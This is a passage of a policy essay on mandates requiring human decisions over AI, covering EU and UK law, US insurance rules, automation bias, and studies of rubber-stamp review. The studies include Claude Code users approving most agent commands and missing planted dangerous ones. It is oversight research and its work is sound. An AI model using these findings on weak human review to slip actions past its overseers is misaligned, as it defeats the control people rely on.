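- **Autonomous workers.** States may exempt people who set their own hours. The Netherlands exempts some workers for earning three times the minimum wage, although high pay does not show that they control their time. Exemptions like this can leave out the professionals most likely to be in a rat race.
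- **Excluded occupations.** Belgium, Greece, Luxembourg and Sweden leave domestic workers out of their general working-time laws, and some states leave out police or firefighters.

The Commission found that most states have satisfactorily written the 48-hour limit into law, and that many have set stricter limits. This does not show that people work less, or how the limit has affected pay and employment. Compliance is also difficult to check in some states. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that states must make employers measure each worker's daily hours reliably, but the Commission still found no clear duty to record those hours in Belgium, Denmark, Cyprus, Malta and Sweden.

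### The case for repeal

Congress wrote the argument for a common rule into the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which governs minimum wages and overtime in the United States. The Act describes substandard labour conditions as "an unfair method of competition", and the Supreme Court accepted that reasoning when it upheld the Act in 1941.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein, in *The Regulatory Hour* (2019), thinks the Court was wrong. He accepts laws against monopoly, force and fraud, but he says an employer who offers willing workers longer hours or lower pay is doing none of these things. The Court worried about businesses that lost out to goods from states with worse conditions. Epstein objects that it ignored the jobs created in those states by making the goods.

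Epstein also argues that an hour is a poor unit for a law to use. An hour of heavy work is harder on a worker than an hour asleep on the premises, and American courts have repeatedly struggled over whether to count sleep as work. European judges, who have had similar trouble, count all on-call time at the workplace as work, but count standby time elsewhere only if the employer's demands severely restrict how the worker can use it. Officials also have to make difficult decisions about whether interns, research assistants and gig workers are employees. Epstein concludes that these laws impose heavy costs, have never brought any social benefit and should be repealed.

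Epstein's strong conclusion depends on employers and workers already settling on hours that suit them, which the rat-race model denies. The evidence on this is mixed. In US surveys going back to the 1960s, more people wanted longer hours than wanted shorter ones. That seems to support Epstein, though someone competing for a promotion might want longer hours only because rivals work them. His complaint about measurement holds whether or not there is a rat race.

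### From hours to judgement

Compliance would be much harder to measure under a human-involvement mandate than under a limit on working hours. An inspector who found a mill running at a quarter past six knew the owner was breaking the law. But a loan officer who spends ten minutes thinking about an application can leave the same records as one who spends ten minutes waiting to approve the AI's recommendation. Law-firm partners also struggle to measure the quality of their associates' work, and many count hours instead. A regulator might similarly count the minutes loan officers spend on each file, but lenders could then meet the requirement without their officers exercising any judgement.

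Competition also worked differently under the Factory Acts. Mill owners competed with other owners who employed similar people for the same 60 hours, and they could make up for lost time by buying faster machines. A lender under a mandate could use AI to prepare its files but not to make the decision, however good AI became at it.

The gap between people and AI is also likely to keep growing. The cheating mill owner gained about 9% more working time, and would have gained the same share ten years later. In the two-lender game, a lender's gain from cheating would rise as AI improved. Lenders might therefore turn against a mandate they had once supported, whereas Gladstone and Graham came to support the Factory Acts after living with them.

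## What counts as a human decision

A regulator can check whether lenders comply with a mandate only if the mandate defines what they have to do. "A human must decide" could mean that a loan officer reads every application, that an officer clicks a button, or that a manager approved the software two years ago. These options differ widely in cost, so a vague rule gives lenders a reason to pick the cheapest.

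### Five kinds of requirement

Mandates can require at least five different things of a lender:

| Requirement | What a lender would have to do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A human present | Keep an officer on duty while the AI makes loans | Whether the officer does anything |
| A human approval | Hold each decision until an officer signs it | Whether the officer reads the file |
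| Human review on request | Have an officer look again if an applicant asks | What happens to applicants who don't ask |
| An office only a human may hold | Appoint only people as directors | Which decisions the directors make themselves |
| A minimum share of human output | Have officers decide, say, 30% of applications | Which applications the officers get |

Company law already reserves some positions for people. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person. But a lender's directors can leave almost all lending decisions to staff or software, so the rule does little to keep those decisions with loan officers. If a mandate instead required people to decide a minimum share of loan applications, a lender could give its officers the ones for which speed matters least and let AI handle the rest.

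An approval requirement puts a *human in the loop*, so no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A lender with a human in the loop may not answer a Friday evening loan application until Monday, while one with a human on the loop can answer within minutes. If a mandate accepts either arrangement, a lender that wants people to approve each loan therefore still faces most of the competitive penalty.

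Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the terms differently in *Humans in the Loop*, defining a human in the loop as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision. They adopt this definition because most regulators think this way, but consider it misleading because people affect algorithmic systems in many other ways.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues warn of a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into this trap when they notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it. They expect the strengths of both, but a person and a machine working together can also fail in new ways. For example, an officer who is good at spotting unusual applications may miss one after the AI has supplied 200 ordinary ones in a row.

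A better rule would start from what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine such roles. A person can correct the system's mistakes, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of the people affected, or be accountable for the result. A person can also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear (the "warm body" role), or help others use the system.

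How much a person must be involved for a decision to count as human depends on their role. Someone who is there to slow the process down needs little expertise, but someone who is there to correct errors must be able to recognise them. Better AI weakens the case for having people correct errors, but not the case for having people protect applicants' dignity.

A person in the accountability role can take the blame for a system without having any control over it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, about the minimum time a person needs to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. The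 driver faced all the criminal liability and Uber faced none, although investigators had found that Uber's safety culture was poor.

### When involvement is real

For most of these roles, a person needs five things:

- **Information.** An officer who sees only the AI's score has nothing to check it against.
- **Competence.** The officer has to know what makes a loan a bad one and where the AI tends to go wrong.
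- **Time.** If a system decides 2,000 applications in an eight-hour day, one officer watching it has about 14 seconds for each.
- **Authority to refuse.** An officer who needs a manager's permission to disagree, or loses a bonus for disagreeing, has little.
- **Some chance of changing the outcome.** If the lender sends the same letter whatever the officer thinks, the officer hasn't decided anything.

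Chiodo and colleagues cite a similar list by Sterz and others that also includes self-control and good intentions. These two additions matter because an officer may have everything on the list above and still approve the AI's choices out of boredom or to get home earlier.

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris shows what can happen when several conditions fail together. To avoid false callouts, fire alarms in France did not call the fire brigade automatically, and a person had to confirm the fire first. The employee who received the alarm was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. The message did not say exactly where the fire was, and the guard he sent climbed to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang his manager, who did not pick up. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. No AI was involved, but the rule required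 a human in the loop, and it did enormous harm that evening.

### A test from computer science

Chiodo and colleagues give a more exact test of whether a person can change the outcome. They model the arrangement as an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, send a query to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a human. A query is a *real query* only if the program could take different paths after the answer, and those paths could lead to different outputs. The human can also stop the program so that it produces no output, but this does not make a query real.

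Counting real queries gives three kinds of arrangement:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The AI refuses a loan, and the officer can only let the refusal go out or hold it back. The output depends on the application alone.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one, and the human's answer is the output. The AI prepares the file, and the officer chooses between a loan, a smaller loan and a refusal. In computational terms this is a many-one reduction.
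- **Involved interaction** has more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. The AI asks whether a gap in someone's employment has an innocent explanation, recalculates, and asks something else. This is a Turing reduction.

Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction, which gives people more opportunities to notice errors and apply their own values. But they also note that involved interaction makes it hard to work out afterwards who caused a bad decision, because each answer changes the next question. Involved interaction also takes more of an officer's time, so in the two-lender game it raises c, the saving from delegation. A mandate requiring it would be worth less to the lenders and more tempting to break.

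The test undervalues vetoes. If an AI proposes to cut off a family's electricity, an employee who can only block the cutoff still decides whether the family has heating that night. Chiodo and colleagues call this role trivial because the employee does not alter the computation, though they accept that a veto may have a crucial safety role. A mandate should judge a veto by what happens to people when the human uses it. Vetoing an AI's refusal of a loan helps the applicant if the lender must then make the loan, but does very little if the application just stays in a queue.

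A real query can also be pointless. A program could prompt the human with "What is 1+1?" and depend on the answer, even though it could have computed the sum itself. An arrangement can also work in theory but be unusable in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but nobody can read a list that long.

The test is harder to apply than to define. An inspector can easily confirm that a lender employs a human somewhere in its process, but to find out how much the lender relies on that human, the inspector has to know what the program would have done if the human had answered differently.

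### Four hard cases

Suppose a lender's clerk has approved all of the AI's last 1,000 recommendations. The clerk may have judged each one carefully and agreed because the AI was right every time. Or the clerk may have been willing to sign anything, in which case the lender could replace the clerk with one line of code. The second case is hollow compliance, where a human meets the letter of the mandate without exercising any real judgement. The difference is whether the clerk would have refused a bad recommendation, and the clerk's record can show this only if it includes some cases in which the AI was wrong.

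A manager who sets the AI's goal once may affect every loan the lender makes. Telling the system to accept 5% more risk, for example, could change thousands of outcomes. But the manager never considers any particular applicant, so nobody in the process could notice that one of them had an unusual reason for missing a payment. If setting the goal counted as a human decision, the mandate would also have no effect on competition, since fully automated lenders have managers who set goals too.

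When a judge signs reasons drafted by AI, whether a human decided the case depends largely on the order of events. If the judge heard the case, reached a verdict and then asked the AI to write it up, a human decided it. The reasons are more doubtful, because they may not be the ones that persuaded the judge, and the losing side needs the real ones to appeal. If the AI also proposed the verdict, the judge's involvement is an endpoint action at best. It is real if the judge knows the evidence well enough to have reached a different verdict. A judge who has read only the draft has the authority to reject the verdict but almost no independent information for judging whether to do so.

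The clearest case of a human decision is a doctor who consults an AI and could overrule it. The doctor has examined the patient, so knows things the AI may not, and can ask the AI further questions. But formal authority to overrule the AI is not enough. A hospital can take away most of the doctor's practical ability to use that authority by allowing four minutes per patient or requiring a written report for each disagreement with the AI.

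### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automatically refusing an online credit application is a standard example. The rule applies to both companies and public bodies, so lenders competing for the same borrowers in the EU must all follow it.

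A requirement for human decision-making would be easy to evade if any human involvement were enough. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with one form of evasion in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. The agency argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew heavily on it. Otherwise, a lender could buy a score and have an employee act on it, and neither company would owe the applicant the protections that apply to automated decisions.

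Chiodo and colleagues use the case to illustrate their categories. The lender's employee seemed to be performing an endpoint action, but if the employee considered only the score, a machine could have done the same, and the arrangement was trivial monitoring. European guidelines from 2018 already called for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Chiodo and colleagues object that neither the GDPR nor the guidelines explain which arrangements would provide such oversight.

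Article 22 also has three large exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if another law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, so the mandate requires human review only on request rather than human involvement in every case. The consent exception could also undo the rule in the same way as the opt-out from Europe's 48-hour working week.

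The contract exception may soon widen under changes to the GDPR that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. The first draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, seemed to drop the change to Article 22's structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this.

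A later draft kept the prohibition but loosened the exception. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, automation could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. In lending, a rejected applicant can currently point to lenders that employ loan officers as evidence that full automation isn't necessary. Under the April wording, that evidence would carry little weight.

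The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form. Competitiveness is one stated reason for the reform. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation".

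### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign the oversight to competent people. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025).

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The list covers information, competence and authority quite well, but it does not mention time or require anyone to look at each decision. Under Article 14, a lender's AI could approve and refuse loans with a human on the loop. Article 22 of the GDPR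 would still apply to those decisions, because the AI Act leaves data-protection law in place.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. The benefit is smaller if they make the same mistakes, for example because both trust the system's confidence score. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation and one may be the system's operator, so the rule may require only one extra person.

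Two private security firms would both have to follow the two-person rule, but police, border and asylum authorities do not have to follow it where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these oversight requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them without changing the text of Article 14. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

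The same regulation makes the eventual rule apply less evenly to competitors. A supplier that put a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A lender that buys an older system in 2028 could therefore face fewer demands than a rival that buys a new one. The regulation also softens a duty to train staff. Organisations must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

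The regulation's main stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards, late appointment of national authorities and the prospect of much higher compliance costs. It mentions competitiveness when it discusses manufacturers that have to follow both the AI Act and older product-safety laws. Most of the stated concern is thus about absolute cost rather than competitiveness. But the wider simplification programme aims to make Europe more competitive, so the two motives are hard to separate.

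Testing compliance will be difficult even when the rules apply. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button, but only an experiment could show whether people press it when they should.

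### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts the central idea of the European guidelines into the statute. But it also removes the general prohibition. Organisations may now fully automate most significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

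For an ordinary loan, a British lender therefore only has to offer review on request. The change applies equally to all lenders in the country, but in practice it helps those that want to automate. A lender that still uses officers for every application now bears the full competitive disadvantage of doing so. The government promoted the Act largely as a way to increase economic growth, which is close to a competitiveness argument, though not specifically a claim that British firms were losing to foreign ones.

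### Insurance denials in the United States

Some US states require a clinician to make certain health insurance decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 2025, forbids AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. Arizona has passed a law that also specifies how the doctor should decide. An insurer's medical director must review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

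These laws require a human decision only when the outcome is bad for the patient. An insurer can let AI approve a scan in seconds and has to pay for a doctor's time only if it wants to refuse one. This keeps the absolute cost down and may make insurers slightly more willing to approve cheap treatments, since refusing them could cost more than paying for them. The insurer's doctor is in a weaker position than a doctor who consults an AI about a patient in the room, because the insurer's doctor usually works from a file and is paid by a company that saves money when treatment is refused.

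Within each state, the rule applies equally to competing insurers, but it does not cover every health plan. Many large US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company only to process the claims. Federal law largely exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance rules, so two patients in the same California hospital can have different rights to a doctor's decision.

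## When human approval becomes a formality

If a rule requires an officer to sign every loan decision, a lender can comply by hiring someone to sign whatever the AI recommends. Even if the lender hires capable officers and tells them to think for themselves, most will probably agree with the AI if agreeing takes a second and disagreeing takes an hour.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Governments began including human reviewers in their rules on algorithms before they had much evidence that reviewers could do the job. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents and found that policymakers rarely cited such evidence.

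The weakest of these rules restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can escape them by adding a person who rubber-stamps the machine's output. Other rules let officials depart from an algorithm's advice, but officials often misjudge when to do so. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. The strictest rules require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems, also persists after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

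Green concluded that such rules make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors from an agency's leaders to its frontline staff. He wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works and to win public approval before adopting an algorithm. He was writing mainly about government, where an agency rarely loses business to a faster one. A lender has the same problems and can also lose business to faster competitors.

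### Two experiments with professionals

The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals earned more if they chose well.

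One group of professionals worked alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, but participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but did not reduce bias by nationality.

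However, these professionals often didn't follow the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. A discriminatory AI can therefore influence even reviewers who ignore much of its advice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, which is a bad sign for a mandate that relies on loan officers to protect applicants from lenders.

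An American experiment found much more deference. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health ideas competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, 72 of the screeners were experts, and the AI was GPT-4, which much better models have since replaced. Some screeners worked alone, some saw the AI's pass-or-fail verdict, and some also saw a written explanation of it.

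The longer summary by Lane and Boussioux (2025) reports that, over 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its verdict. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports agreement of 54% among people who never saw the verdict and roughly 75% among those who did. The AI thus seems to have changed about one decision in five.

More agreement with the AI does not necessarily make decisions worse. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people alone. Explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, but did not improve their decisions any more than bare verdicts did. A later version, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that bare verdicts improved decisions and explained ones did not, because screeners went along with well-written arguments for rejecting ideas that an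 expert panel would have kept.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group deferred and the other did not. But they suggest that knowing a reviewer is present is of little help in predicting what the reviewer will do.

### Why reviewers stop checking

Deferring to an AI can be sensible for the reviewer even when it is bad for the applicant. In the model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people accept an AI's advice unless their own judgement is better by enough to justify the effort of using it. If thinking a case through takes 1 unit of effort and a correct decision is worth 20 units to the reviewer, they will think only if they are at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the AI. As the AI improves, fewer cases meet that condition.

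Experience doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. Pan's *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to under 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

An AI's advice also makes people less willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions they designed so that the AI's answer would be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that when people had AI, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Similarly, a loan officer who would otherwise phone an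 applicant about a gap in their income might accept the AI's guess instead.

Employers often add to the pressure. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that scarce time and productivity targets turn review into routine acceptance. In his research, people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

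Refusing the AI's advice also has personal drawbacks. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which people who met conflicting advice from an AI became less confident in their judgements, and those who rejected the advice lost the most confidence. Having to write a report on every disagreement makes refusal even harder. Officers who follow the AI and approve a bad loan can point to its recommendation, but if they wrongly overrule it, the mistake is clearly their own.

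Some reviewers may prefer not to know what they are approving. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people make lending decisions using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

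### Losing the skill to disagree

Even a reviewer who wants to check the AI may gradually lose the ability. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. The lawyer may stop noticing when a clause is missing, because people learn to notice this by drafting contracts.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates how much practice would prevent this. In its model, people gain skill by working on cases that the AI gets wrong and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. Skill stays constant if they work through a share of cases

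h = γ/(φπ + γ),

where φ is the rate at which they learn, γ is the rate at which they forget and π is the AI's error rate. Suppose φ is five times γ. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, people must work through 67% of all cases themselves. If it errs in only 2%, the share rises to 91%, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than nine cases in ten.

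That would leave a hospital with almost none of the time it hoped to save. The share is smaller if people also learn by checking correct answers. If they learn a fifth as much from those as from errors, the share at a 2% error rate falls from 91% to about 48%. How much an officer learns by confirming that an AI was right therefore matters for any mandate.

### Reviews that take seconds

One US health insurer gave its doctors a system for signing claim denials in bulk. Pan reports that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial and that the insurer denied more than 300,000 claims in two months. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, while at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for those two months. A rule that required only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing, since the insurer already had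 one on every denial.

People who supervise AI agents approve nearly everything as well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts the approval rate at 93% earlier in 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users let the agent do more by itself as they gain experience.

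Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that nobody reads them. Anthropic therefore gave 1,053 paid professional testers one clearly dangerous command each, mixed in with ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of them blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the result to promote an automatic replacement for human approval. But so few testers blocked the command that more careful ones would probably still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

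The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. A plan is longer than a command but comes up less often, and the user probably has an opinion about it. A mandate might therefore get more real judgement from people by requiring them to make a few important decisions than by requiring them to approve everything.

### The race inside the rule

A mandate for human decision-making is supposed to stop lenders from gaining an advantage by removing people from decisions. If it requires only human approval, lenders can still gain an advantage by making approval quicker. Suppose officers at two competing lenders spend ten minutes on each application. The second lender cuts this to eight, hires fewer officers and lowers its rates. The first then cuts to seven. An inspector would find no breach at either lender, and both can keep cutting until their officers click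 to approve applications without reviewing them.

In the two-lender game, each lender got a payoff of 13 when both had humans make the decisions properly, and a lender that secretly delegated got 15. Suppose a clerk who signs everything costs 0.2. A lender that employs one while its rival reviews properly gets 14.8, which is almost as good as secret delegation and much safer, because the lender can show an inspector a signature on every file. If its rival already has such a clerk, the lender gets 9 by reviewing properly and 10.8 by hiring a clerk too.

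Both lenders therefore employ clerks and get payoffs of 10.8, compared with 11 without any mandate. The rule has recreated the prisoner's dilemma it was meant to solve, and each lender now also pays a clerk's wages.

The temptation to delegate may be large. Anthropic reports that business users who replaced permission requests with its automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, but the figure would still give a software firm reason to worry if its engineers read every command. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers.

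Employers also have to pay more to keep reviewers attentive as AI gets better. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on this problem. Suppose that checking a file takes an officer effort worth $1 and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI errs in 10% of files, checking corrects a wrong decision 5% of the time, so a bonus of $20 for each correct decision just repays the effort. If the AI errs in 1% of files, the bonus has to be $200, and the lender has to pay it on almost every file. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of getting any effort from reviewers grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

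### Which remedies help?

Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites an experiment by Bansal and others in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review system built this way, which shows the two assessments side by side once both are complete. A loan officer in a hurry could still enter a careless first answer and then switch to the AI's, but the lender's records would show the switch. The drawback is that people have to do all the work they did before the AI arrived, so the lender saves almost nothing on their time.

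A rule requiring reviewers to explain each decision in writing may not ensure that they think it through, because people can repeat an AI's arguments as their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal analysis study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of several points where two choices were defensible, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists made the agent's choice 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When asked for their reasons, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. A regulator reading their reasons would have thought they had made the decisions carefully and independently.

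Studies have found mixed results on whether explanations from the AI improve human decisions. In an experiment described in the McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people guessed from biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. They overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted words related to gender, but their decisions were no better or fairer. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better result for parole decisions, using explanations designed to show bias, though its AI recommendations were simulated. Researchers quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* suggest that people may use an explanation mainly when reading it is easier than doing the task. Reading an explanation that points to one wrong figure in a loan application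 would be easier than reviewing the whole application, but reading a two-page summary of the applicant's finances might not be.

Capping caseloads might help, because testers in the Claude Code test caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as late. But even the fresh testers missed more than four in five, so a cap alone would still have let most dangerous commands through. A minimum review time stops a doctor from signing 3,000 denials an hour, though it can't make the doctor read them. There is some evidence that attention matters. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) reports from mouse-tracking data that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria overruled the AI more often. Those screeners may simply have been more sceptical to begin with.

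Both measures have an advantage in a competitive market because the law can hold every lender to the same number. If it sets a minimum of ten minutes per file, the second lender can no longer gain by cutting to eight.

A lender can plant fake files with known mistakes among the real ones and check whether officers catch them. This measures attention directly, as the Claude Code test did, and can also restore the reason to pay attention. In the bonus example, an AI that erred in 1% of files required a $200 bonus. Adding one faulty fake for every ten real files raises the overall error rate to 10%, which lowers the necessary bonus to $20. Officers then have about a tenth more files to read. They may learn to recognise the fakes, and a lender that only wants to appear compliant would plant obvious ones, so someone other than the lender should probably write them.

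Paying people more for accurate answers helps somewhat, even without planted errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

**Rotation.** The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. For example, officers could decide applications unaided one week in four. That is well below the 48% of cases in the more hopeful version of the skill-loss model above, though that figure depends on made-up rates of learning and forgetting. A struggling lender could also easily postpone rotation, because the damage appears only years later.

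### When agreeing is the right decision

Some reviewers rarely overrule an AI because it is rarely wrong. With an AI that good, an imperfect reviewer who overrules it more often may do harm. Suppose an officer catches half of the AI's errors but also reverses 3% of its correct decisions. For every 1,000 applications:

| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors the officer fixes | Errors the officer adds | Errors after review |
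|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |

The officer is equally good in every row. Review prevents many errors when the AI is poor, but once the AI's error rate falls below about 6%, review adds more errors than it removes.

Forcing people to disagree would make this worse. Green notes that guidance from European and British data-protection authorities treats a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. Suppose an AI errs in 2% of its decisions, and a lender responds to this guidance by making officers overrule 10% of them. At least 80 of every 100 reversals would be mistakes. Green thinks an algorithm that needs so many corrections should be improved or dropped.

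Recent comparisons partly support this objection. In the Claude Code test, the automatic check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, and adding human review would have raised that to 89.6%. The check caught 800 commands that a human had approved, while humans caught only 6 that it had missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In the European hiring and lending experiment, most professionals would have earned more if they had given up their own judgement, but following the generic AI would also have meant discriminating more.

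People often make poor use of good advice. Researchers interviewed by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy found that fact-checkers underused an AI mainly because they overrated their own information. People can also give an AI too much weight when it only repeats what they already know, and a newer MIT study, described in WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), found that this can make joint performance worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* predicts that the gap between what AI could achieve and what people achieve with it will widen as AI improves.

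This objection is weaker where human review is meant to protect applicants' dignity. It also doesn't justify hollow compliance. A clerk who signs without reading does nothing for an applicant's dignity, and if accuracy is what matters, the lender could do without the clerk and save the clerk's wages.

People may also still improve decisions in some kinds of case. In a study of credit lending, the German research institute HIIG concludes that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A lender could let AI decide the clear applications and give officers enough time for the rest, as long as it used something other than the AI's own confidence to determine which were clear.

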